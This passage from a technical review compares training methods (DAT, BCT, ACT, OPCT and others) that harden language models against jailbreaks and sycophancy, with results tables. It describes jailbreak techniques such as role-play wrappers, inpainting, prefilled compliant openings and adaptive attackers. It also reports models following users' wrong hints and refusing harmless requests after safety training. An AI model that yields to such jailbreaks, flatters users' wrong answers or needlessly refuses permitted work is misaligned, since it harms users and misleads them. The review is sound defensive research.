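| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
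| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

DAT is far ahead when a defence is counted as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds, but nearly all of that lead comes from the inpainting attack. On the other four attacks, MixAT does about as well or slightly better. The inpainting test favours DAT because it uses the same kind of generated prompt as DAT's training. None of the five attacks specifically tests the past-tense requests or translations that motivated the method. Still, for most behaviours at least one inpainting prompt got past each earlier defence, and such prompts also work across different models, so DAT reduces a real weakness.

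The Llama results also suggest that a range of wordings and a search around each wording are both necessary. Embedding attacks alone stop Best-of-N but leave inpainting at 88%, while generated prompts alone bring inpainting down to 23% but leave Best-of-N at 88%. Adding text attacks to embedding attacks, as *MixAT* (2025) does, helps against PAIR but only a little against inpainting.

Training on more generated prompts improved robustness, up to the largest number tested. Inpainting succeeded against Llama on 54% of the test behaviours after training with one prompt per behaviour and on 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. The choice of prompts mattered even more than their number. At equal compliance, inpainting succeeded on 61% of the test behaviours after training on the 16 least effective candidates per behaviour, compared with 22% for the 16 most effective and 54%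 for a single effective prompt.

Despite its KL term, DAT made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell by almost 20 points on Llama and 28 points on Qwen. Scores on capability benchmarks fell less. Llama's MMLU score was unchanged, while Qwen lost 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.6 on the easier set of ARC science questions.

The likely reason is that the KL term only covers the prompts in its data. UltraChat consists of ordinary conversations and probably contains few questions like the shop owner's, so training can change which borderline prompts the model refuses without changing the answers that the KL term measures. Models trained with circuit breakers kept their compliance rate on XSTest, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the retain set. The score therefore doesn't test generalisation, though it suggests that a retain loss can preserve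 compliance on borderline prompts when its data includes them.

The comparison also depends on λ, the weight of the retain loss. On Llama, λ was 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for the CAT baseline, so DAT's equal XSTest score may partly reflect a stronger pull towards the original model. On Qwen, where λ was 0.25 for both, DAT's compliance rate on safe prompts was 8 points lower than CAT's. When Hu and colleagues varied λ and the number of attack steps on Llama, DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at similar levels of compliance.

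### A KL limit on the training data

The method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, called WARDEN, also uses KL, but for a different purpose. Ordinary adversarial training gives every attacked prompt equal weight. WARDEN trains against the least favourable weights Q that stay within a KL distance ρ of equal weights P. Leaving out a small stabilising term, it minimises

max over Q of E over Q [ loss ], with KL(Q || P) ≤ ρ

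This KL term compares two sets of weights on training examples, so it does not keep the model's outputs close to a reference. The solution weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), and the method adjusts τ during training. For three prompts with losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 38% of the weight at τ = 10 and 79% at τ = 1.

On Mistral 7B, this reweighting reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, while compliance with the 40 harmless requests fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr 7B, it reduced the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but compliance fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The version for CAT reached 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B, but compliance fell by 35 percentage points. Another way of setting τ kept compliance at 100% but reduced attack success only from 6.25% to 4.5%. Extra weight on the hardest attacks pushes the model harder towards refusal,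 while the retain loss, if there is one, stays the same.

### After the model has started to comply

DAT's fixed refusals leave another weakness. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) gave a DAT-trained Qwen model the first few tokens of a compliant answer. The model refused much less often and usually complied or produced broken text. This is the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models.

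They prove that two models can have the same loss on fixed answers even though one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's predictions after different openings as independent. In a real network, the same weights produce all these predictions, so some recovery may carry over from one opening to another, but the loss does not ensure it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace the fixed refusal with the frozen model's predictions on the clean prompt. They apply reverse KL both to the text the student writes under attack and to its answers to harmless UltraChat prompts. They report that their combined attacks succeeded less often than against DAT on two models, and that recovery from compliant openings was better. Some over-refusal remained, even though reverse KL penalises new refusals more heavily than forward KL does.

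## Training Gemini and Gemma to answer as if the jailbreak were absent

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the model's own answer to the clean prompt as their anchor, and a fixed refusal is a poor substitute for it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) had used the same anchor two years earlier for a different problem. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop language models from arguing for whichever answer the prompt favoured.

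### Biased reasoning in GPT-3.5

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. If the user adds "I think the answer is B", the model's reasoning often concludes that B is correct and almost never mentions the remark. Chua and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo each question without such a remark and stored its reasoning and answer. They then added a remark that favoured a randomly chosen option and fine-tuned the model to give the stored response. Because the option was random, the remark was sometimes right, so the training didn't encourage the model to contradict the user. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

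The training data contained 10,000 of these pairs, half without chain-of-thought, and 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own answers. Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. On question sets outside the training data, the difference fell from 23% to 3% for the type of remark used in training. It fell to 16% for a control model fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts, so part of the improvement came from fine-tuning alone.

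Across eight biases that were not in the training data, the average fell from 43% to 27%, a relative reduction of 37%, compared with 38% for the control. The improvement varied by bias. The model changed a correct answer after "Are you sure?" 17% of the time, down from 50%, but an argument for a wrong option still worked 59% of the time, down from 67%. Sensitivity to the order of two options hardly changed. BCT can't target that bias directly because options always come in some order, which leaves no clean prompt to use as an anchor. The model also didn't become more consistent when other wording changed, so it had learned to ignore certain kinds of cue rather than irrelevant details in general.

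Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5% after BCT, while the control scored 61.1%. The drop was larger on less ordinary tasks, such as copying out a text that contains small mistakes, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% and the control scored 49.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to ignore instructions that only looked misleading.

### From user opinions to jailbreaks

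Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treated jailbreaks as the same kind of problem. At Google DeepMind, they trained four open-weight Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its thinking mode turned off.

The jailbreak data came from harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, each wrapped in several ways. Some wrappers asked for role-play, some added odd text before or after the request, and some hid it in a long list of harmless ones. The model answered both the clean and wrapped versions, and a pair stayed in the training set only if the model refused the clean one and complied with the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the original model refused.

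The first condition keeps unsafe answers out of the anchor, and the second concentrates training on wrappers that work. Together, they leave only wrapped prompts that end in a refusal, with none like the harmless film scene in which a store detective trains a new guard.

BCT then minimises

L = E[ −ln p(y | x′) ], with y sampled from p₀(· | x)

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the wrapped prompt, p₀ the model before training and p the model in training. This is ordinary fine-tuning, for one pass through the data. Without the filter it would amount to forward KL towards the original model's clean-prompt distribution. The filter removes the compliant answers from that distribution. For the shoplifting anchor with 60% short refusals, 39% explained ones and 1% compliance, the filtered target has about 61%, 39% and 0%. The target is therefore slightly safer than the original model.

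### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which grew out of *activation patching*. For each token, a language model's layers pass along a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. Patching records the activations from one prompt and writes them over the corresponding ones while the model processes another prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, patching clean-prompt activations into the wrapped prompt at every layer raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Patching a single middle layer raised it only to 65%.

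Patching needs the clean prompt, which a deployed model does not have when a user sends a jailbreak. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself:

L = E[ average over l and t of ‖ h(x′)ₗ,ₜ − stop-gradient[ h₀(x)ₗ,ₜ ] ‖² ]

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained at layer l and token position t, and h₀ denotes those of the original model. The loss covers only the prompt, so training doesn't require generating or storing answers.

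The two prompts differ in length and wording, so most of their tokens have no obvious counterpart. Training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues applied the loss only to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. The activations at these tokens still carry information about the wrapper, because they depend on all the preceding text. If the film scene comes first and the shoplifting question last, the shared ending includes the whole question. If the user adds "stay in character" after the question, the shared ending is only the few formatting tokens that close the user's turn. ACT then has far fewer tokens to train on, but Irpan and colleagues report that it still reduced such jailbreaks.

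### Sycophancy without a loss on MMLU

The sycophancy experiments took training questions from the same sources as Chua and colleagues, and the user always preferred a wrong answer. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Original | Stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
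|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

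"Stale answers" means fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer is the model's response to the clean prompt and the other is its response to the wrapped prompt, so DPO resembles BCT but also trains the model away from its current bad answer.

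BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Both clearly reduced it on the three larger Gemma models, where MMLU accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. Gemini had less sycophancy to remove, and ACT lowered its MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points while barely changing sycophancy.

These tests can't show what happens when the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods on the same data. To questions that the model got wrong on its own, they added a hint pointing either to the correct answer or to another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount or, if anything, slightly more for the correct hints.

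This follows from the loss, which a model minimizes by ignoring the hint whether or not it is true. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used the correct labels to choose its targets, but it mostly weakened the effect overall instead of making it selective. Plain MMLU questions contain no hints, so an unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule out this side effect. The effect also depended on the hint's position. Training placed every hint before the question, and when the hint came at the very end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence.

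### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks the two methods came apart. ClearHarm is a set of plainly harmful requests, which Irpan and colleagues wrapped in jailbreaks, and WildGuardTest supplied jailbreak attempts that people had checked. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from the adversarial harmless part of WildJailbreak. "Stale answers" here means refusals from the previous model generation, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All figures are percentages:

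| Model | Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stale answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
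| Gemma 3 27B | Original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stale answers | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |

On Gemini, BCT cut the attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%. The original model had an average ASR of 57.5% across the two attack sets and answered an average of 93.8% of prompts across the two harmless sets. BCT lowered these averages to 5.7% and 75.5%, and ACT lowered them to 38.1% and 88.3%. Training with both losses gave 6.6% and 75.7%, almost the same as BCT alone. ACT's optimal weight is a ten-thousandth of BCT's, and Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradients dominated the combined training.

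BCT reduced the share of harmless prompts answered much less on Gemma 3 27B, from 95.1% to 91.2%, while cutting average ASR from 66.0% to 14.7%. DPO blocked more attacks on that model but left it answering only 81.1% of harmless prompts. ACT's results varied widely. On Gemma 2 27B it cut ClearHarm ASR from 71.3% to 13.5% with no loss on either harmless set, but on Gemma 3 4B ASR fell only from 88.8% to 72.4%.

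All of these attacks were static, and some of the test wrappers had appeared in training. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both methods on five reasoning models and used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Both defences worked well against static jailbreaks. Against the adaptive attackers, ACT kept the attack success rate near zero on three of the five models, while BCT's protection was much less reliable. BCT's lead in the Gemini results may therefore not carry over to reasoning models or to adaptive attacks.

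### Do BCT and ACT learn the same thing?

Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy and concluded that BCT and ACT find "mechanistically different solutions". If the solutions were the same, lowering one loss should lower the other. But the distance between clean and wrapped activations rose during BCT, and the cross-entropy on the clean answers barely changed during ACT, even though the activations moved closer together.

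This is possible because each loss constrains only part of what the model does. BCT trains the model's output but not the computation behind it, so the model can still clearly represent the wrapper internally and learn to refuse when one is present. ACT pushes the model to represent the request as if it had no wrapper, and relies on the model's existing handling of plain requests to produce the refusal. That difference would also explain why BCT caused more over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues similarly guess that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

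Models with different training curves may still use the same mechanism. Gupta and colleagues examined a small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry a user's hint to the answer. After training with any of the four methods, resetting these heads to their clean-prompt values corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Both methods thus seem to weaken the same existing pathway without removing it, at least for hints in multiple-choice questions.

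### How much of the over-refusal is avoidable?

An 18-point fall in harmless prompts answered is serious, but the measurement is rough. The XSTest sample had 86 prompts and the WildJailbreak sample 105, so one prompt moves the score by about one point. BCT's fall on WildJailbreak, from 98.1% to 73.1%, is far too large to be chance. Its fall on XSTest is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The small samples also weaken the claim that ACT barely reduces the share of harmless prompts answered, since Gemini's XSTest score fell eight points with ACT.

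Both sets consist of prompts that look harmful, so the average user would see fewer needless refusals than these figures suggest. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On borderline responses, Irpan and colleagues agreed with its verdicts about needless refusals 79% of the time.

The reported results also depend on how the training run was chosen. For each method, Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation prompts. To illustrate, BCT's test averages on Gemini give a harmonic mean of 0.84. A milder run with an ASR of 20% that answered 85% of harmless prompts would score 0.82 and be passed over, though many developers might prefer it. Some BCT runs did make smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

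Jailbreak training with BCT may also have reduced Gemini's general capabilities. After this training, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, nearly five points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiments. Gemma 3 27B had no such drop. Irpan and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the test conditions may have differed.

The training data contained no harmless requests because Irpan and colleagues wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that mixing in suitable data, which is standard practice, would fix the over-refusal. Evidence from other work mostly supports this expectation.

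The first is that mixing recovers only part of the loss. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on jailbreaks that sometimes worked, using the model's own safe answers to the same wrapped prompts as targets. The answers come from a different source than in BCT, but the data is one-sided in the same way. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, while refusal of harmless prompts in jailbreak form rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Alternating the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same form lowered refusal to 49.0% and raised ASR to 5.1%. When the jailbreaks were chosen at random instead of for being the hardest, mixing lowered refusal to 30.0%, with an ASR of 7.9%.

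The kind of harmless data also matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 with no safety training and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They mixed in either about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset or 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. With Alpaca, the model refused 99.9% of the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 95.8% of school mathematics questions. With the 248 matched prompts, it refused 59.2% and 1.0%. The matched prompts left the model somewhat less safe, with an ASR of 8.0% instead of 1.4% on one test, but they prevented many more unnecessary refusals with far fewer examples.

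Consistency training makes such data easy to produce, because the model can answer a harmless prompt without the film wrapper and then train to give the same answer with the wrapper added. Shah and colleagues added a simpler version, using unwrapped Alpaca prompts, to both losses and found that it restored general ability, "especially for BCT". They measured this on general tasks, so their result doesn't show how the training affects harmless role-play.

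Mixing in ordinary instructions also seems to reduce BCT's benefits only slightly, at least for biased reasoning. When Chua and colleagues mixed 2,000 BCT examples with 98,000 ordinary instructions, untrained biases fell on average by about as much as in the main model. Accuracy on the tasks that require copying a user's mistakes was 49.9%, about the same as the control's and almost five points higher than with equal amounts of BCT and instruction data.

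### Fresh and stale anchors

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for generating the anchor from the current model instead of reusing an old dataset. One is *specification staleness*. If a company changes its rules about what to refuse or how to phrase a refusal, a model trained on an old dataset still learns the old rules. With BCT, the company can teach the model the new rules on plain requests, generate new answers, and train the model to give those answers to wrapped prompts too. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues call this a major advantage and recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training. The argument is based on how the method works, and none of the experiments tested it by changing the rules.

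The second reason, *capability staleness*, is that training on answers from an older and weaker model may make the new one less capable. The experiments did test this, with mixed results. In the sycophancy runs, training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak runs, training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than BCT on harmless prompts (85.1% answered on average) but worse on attacks (12.6% ASR). On Gemma 3 4B, stale refusals cut ClearHarm ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, but the model answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

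A likely explanation is the size of the gap between the two models. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash and came from another company, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.5 Flash's immediate predecessor. The content also differs, since a stale answer to a knowledge question can teach wrong facts and poor reasoning, while a refusal contains little that could be out of date. Even so, on all three models that Irpan and colleagues compared, jailbreak training with stale refusals left MMLU accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT did.

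BCT's fresh answers are still off-policy because the model generates them before training begins. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares BCT with on-policy training.

### The style of the anchor

BCT trains the model to copy how the anchor refuses as well as whether it refuses. One test prompt combined instructions to play a boastful know-it-all who never declines a question with a request for steps to extract a drug ingredient. After BCT, Gemini dropped the role and gave a standard refusal. After ACT, it stayed in character, boasted, and warned about the dangers without giving the steps. Irpan and colleagues found that ACT produced more evasions like this and more explanation in its refusals. They suggest that training on specific words makes responses less varied after BCT.

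A bias can also survive in a less visible form when a model copies clean-looking answers. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) addresses this problem.

If the model's answer to the clean prompt is a bare "I can't help with that", BCT trains it to give the same answer to every wrapped version of the prompt. A developer who wants a more useful response has to improve the answer to the clean prompt first. OpenAI's *safe-completions*, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, are one alternative to bare refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational detail when a full answer would be risky, and otherwise refuses with a reason and some alternatives.

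The first stage of training has much in common with BCT. A model answers each prompt with the relevant safety policy attached, a judge removes unsafe answers, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give the remaining ones without the policy in view. The anchor thus comes from a prompt with *extra* text, where BCT's comes from a prompt with text removed. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

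r = h · s

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets nothing however helpful it is. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and one that points the user to a safe alternative might get 0.5. Helpfulness includes this indirect kind, so the model has a reason to do more than refuse.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difference with a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The older o3 model treated the question as innocent and answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

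Yuan and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30%. The automatic graders found the largest gain on prompts with malicious intent, where the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

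Neither team combined safe-completions with BCT. The loss would work unchanged, but the data filter would need to change, because Irpan and colleagues keep a pair only when the model refuses the clean prompt, and a model trained with safe-completions often gives a partial answer instead. The new filter would have to check that the answer to the clean prompt is safe and the answer to the wrapped prompt is not, which is harder to judge than whether a response is a refusal.

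## Training on the model's own answers with reverse KL

BCT generates its target answers before training starts, so the student gets no training in recovering from its own bad openings. Han and colleagues at New York University published on-policy consistency training (OPCT) in May 2026. In OPCT, the student generates its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that answer token by token.

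The method adapts *on-policy distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger teacher's scores on the small model's own text. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested this with several divergences and found that the best one depends on the task. OPCT's teacher has the same size and original weights as the student, and it gives better answers only because it is given a better prompt.

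### A score for every token

The student samples an answer y to the wrapped prompt x′. The teacher then reads the clean prompt x followed by that same answer, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for token t is the gap

gₜ = ln p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln p(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the teacher and p the student. A positive gap makes the token more likely in that place, and a negative gap makes it less likely. Averaged over the tokens that the student might write there, −gₜ is the reverse KL, KL(student || teacher).

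Suppose the student responds to the film-wrapped shoplifting request with an answer that begins "Sure, kid, but":

| Token | Student's probability, film prompt | Teacher's probability, plain request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.003 | −5.30 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| kid | 0.30 | 0.002 | −5.01 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 |

The teacher would almost never open with "Sure", so training strongly discourages it. After "Sure, kid," the teacher predicts that the speaker will back out, so training encourages "but".

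The word "kid" is harmless, but its penalty is almost as large as the one for "Sure", because nothing in the plain request suggests a film character. Since the penalty measures disagreement rather than harm, OPCT, like BCT, will tend to make a model drop its role.

The teacher's scores can also be lenient late in an answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service Han and colleagues used, shows a student treating a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, because the text before it made that answer predictable. Similarly, after a long compliant opening, the teacher may assign a fairly high probability to the next harmful step. In the sycophancy runs, Han and colleagues also gave each token a share of the gaps at later tokens,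 with the share multiplied by 0.9 for each token of distance. Thinking Machines found no benefit from this in its own tests.

Developers can get this update from ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by removing the reward and replacing the original model with the clean-prompt teacher. At the optimum, the student's distribution of answers to x′ exactly matches the teacher's distribution for x.

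On harmless prompts without a wrapper, the student and teacher start out identical, so every gap between them is zero and the weights don't change. Cross-entropy on written answers still changes the weights, as it does in CAT's retain loss. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on its own unmodified answers, at every practical learning rate.

### Sycophancy

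Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 multiple-choice prompts in which the user favours a wrong option. The baseline was BCT with one answer per question, the original model's most likely response to the clean version. In the table, each cell shows how often the model chose the user's wrong option, followed by how much more often it did so than without the user's remark. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

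| Model | Original | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 10.3 | 12.9 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 / 9.7 | 11.2 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 2.4 |

The models choose the same wrong option 5% to 6% of the time even without the user's remark, and a consistency loss should not be expected to remove those errors. BCT removed a little under half of the additional errors that the remark causes, and OPCT removed about three quarters. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

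In one remaining error, a user asked the BCT-trained Qwen3-8B which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer and said that "a leading expert" favoured saturated fat. The model cited the trial that points to beta-carotene supplements but chose saturated fat because the user's expert had. After OPCT, the model cited the trial and gave the right answer.

The user's suggestion was wrong in both training and testing, so a student could also do well by learning to avoid whatever the user proposes. Chua and colleagues had prevented this by choosing the suggested option at random. The tests here can't distinguish a model that ignores suggestions from one that distrusts them.

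### When the teacher sees more than the student

In the jailbreak and sycophancy runs, the teacher's prompt leaves something out, but Han and colleagues also tried giving the teacher an extra safety fact. For example, a user might ask how to use dry ice to cool a storage room with no airflow. The teacher's system prompt includes the fact that dry ice needs ventilation because carbon dioxide builds up, along with an instruction to give a helpful answer that includes the warning. The student gets only the question. If it starts listing steps without a warning, the teacher's scores push it towards mentioning the hazard, and after training it should mention the hazard without being reminded.

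SAGE-Eval measures whether this carries over to other subjects. The models were trained on 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, then tested on 50 about animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three models and about the same on the third.

A response passes SAGE-Eval if it gives the warning, suggests something safer or refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A companion benchmark, Safe-SAGE-Eval, therefore uses related questions without the hazard, such as which snacks suit a 12-month-old, and counts any one-sentence refusal as a failure. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least as high on the companion after OPCT as before, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

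That drop is probably milder than it looks. The score averages, over nine thresholds from 0% to 100%, the share of facts whose pass rate reaches each threshold. Six of the nine thresholds are above 80%, so small lapses lower the score disproportionately. A fact with a 95% pass rate reaches only five of the nine. If nine of the 52 facts slipped from 100% to 95%, the score would fall by 0.08. Han and colleagues likewise attribute the drop to a few facts rather than to a general rise in refusals.

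However, the twin misses longer refusals that also offer something safe. Asked for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, Qwen3-4B declined after OPCT and explained the choking hazard. That is much better than the supervised model's recipe, but a recipe with quartered tomatoes would have been better still. The teacher's instructions had told it not to refuse.

### Jailbreaks and general ability

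For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with one role-play wrapper, and kept half for testing. An answer counted as a successful attack only if a judge found it both convincing and specific.

The adaptive attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning separately against each defended model. It had eight sessions of five attempts at each of 83 held-out requests and could read the target's replies and scores between attempts. A request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts worked.

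The last three columns give accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition problems) and IFEval (the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction). All figures are percentages:

| Model | Training | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
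| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Original | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

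The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT under adaptive attack. The abstract reports an average defence rate of 87%, which would mean an ASR of 13%, but the text of the results section reports an average ASR of 5%. The figures above come from the detailed results table, where the average ASR is 9.6%.

The two methods differ little under static attacks. Under adaptive attack, BCT let through 14 of the 83 requests on Qwen3-4B and 10 on Qwen3-8B, while OPCT let through none on the 4B model and one on the 8B model. With 83 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 4.4%. The attacker also wrote only role-play and scenario prompts, the same style as in training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

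BCT's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b is almost no evidence that the method works, because training had severely damaged the model's abilities. The trained model solves fewer than 7% of its mathematics problems, so it may be unable to write usable instructions for anything, and the judge would count those failures as safe.

OPCT preserved far more capability, but its losses were larger than the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, and the other two models lost 12 and 16 points on IFEval. Sycophancy training caused smaller losses. On that task, gpt-oss-20b lost about 7 points or less with OPCT and 15 to 35 points with supervised fine-tuning.

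### Why did gpt-oss-20b collapse?

GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% and Qwen3-8B scored 16.7%. Lost knowledge can't explain scores below chance, so on most questions gpt-oss-20b must have refused, stopped partway or written something the grader could not read as an answer.

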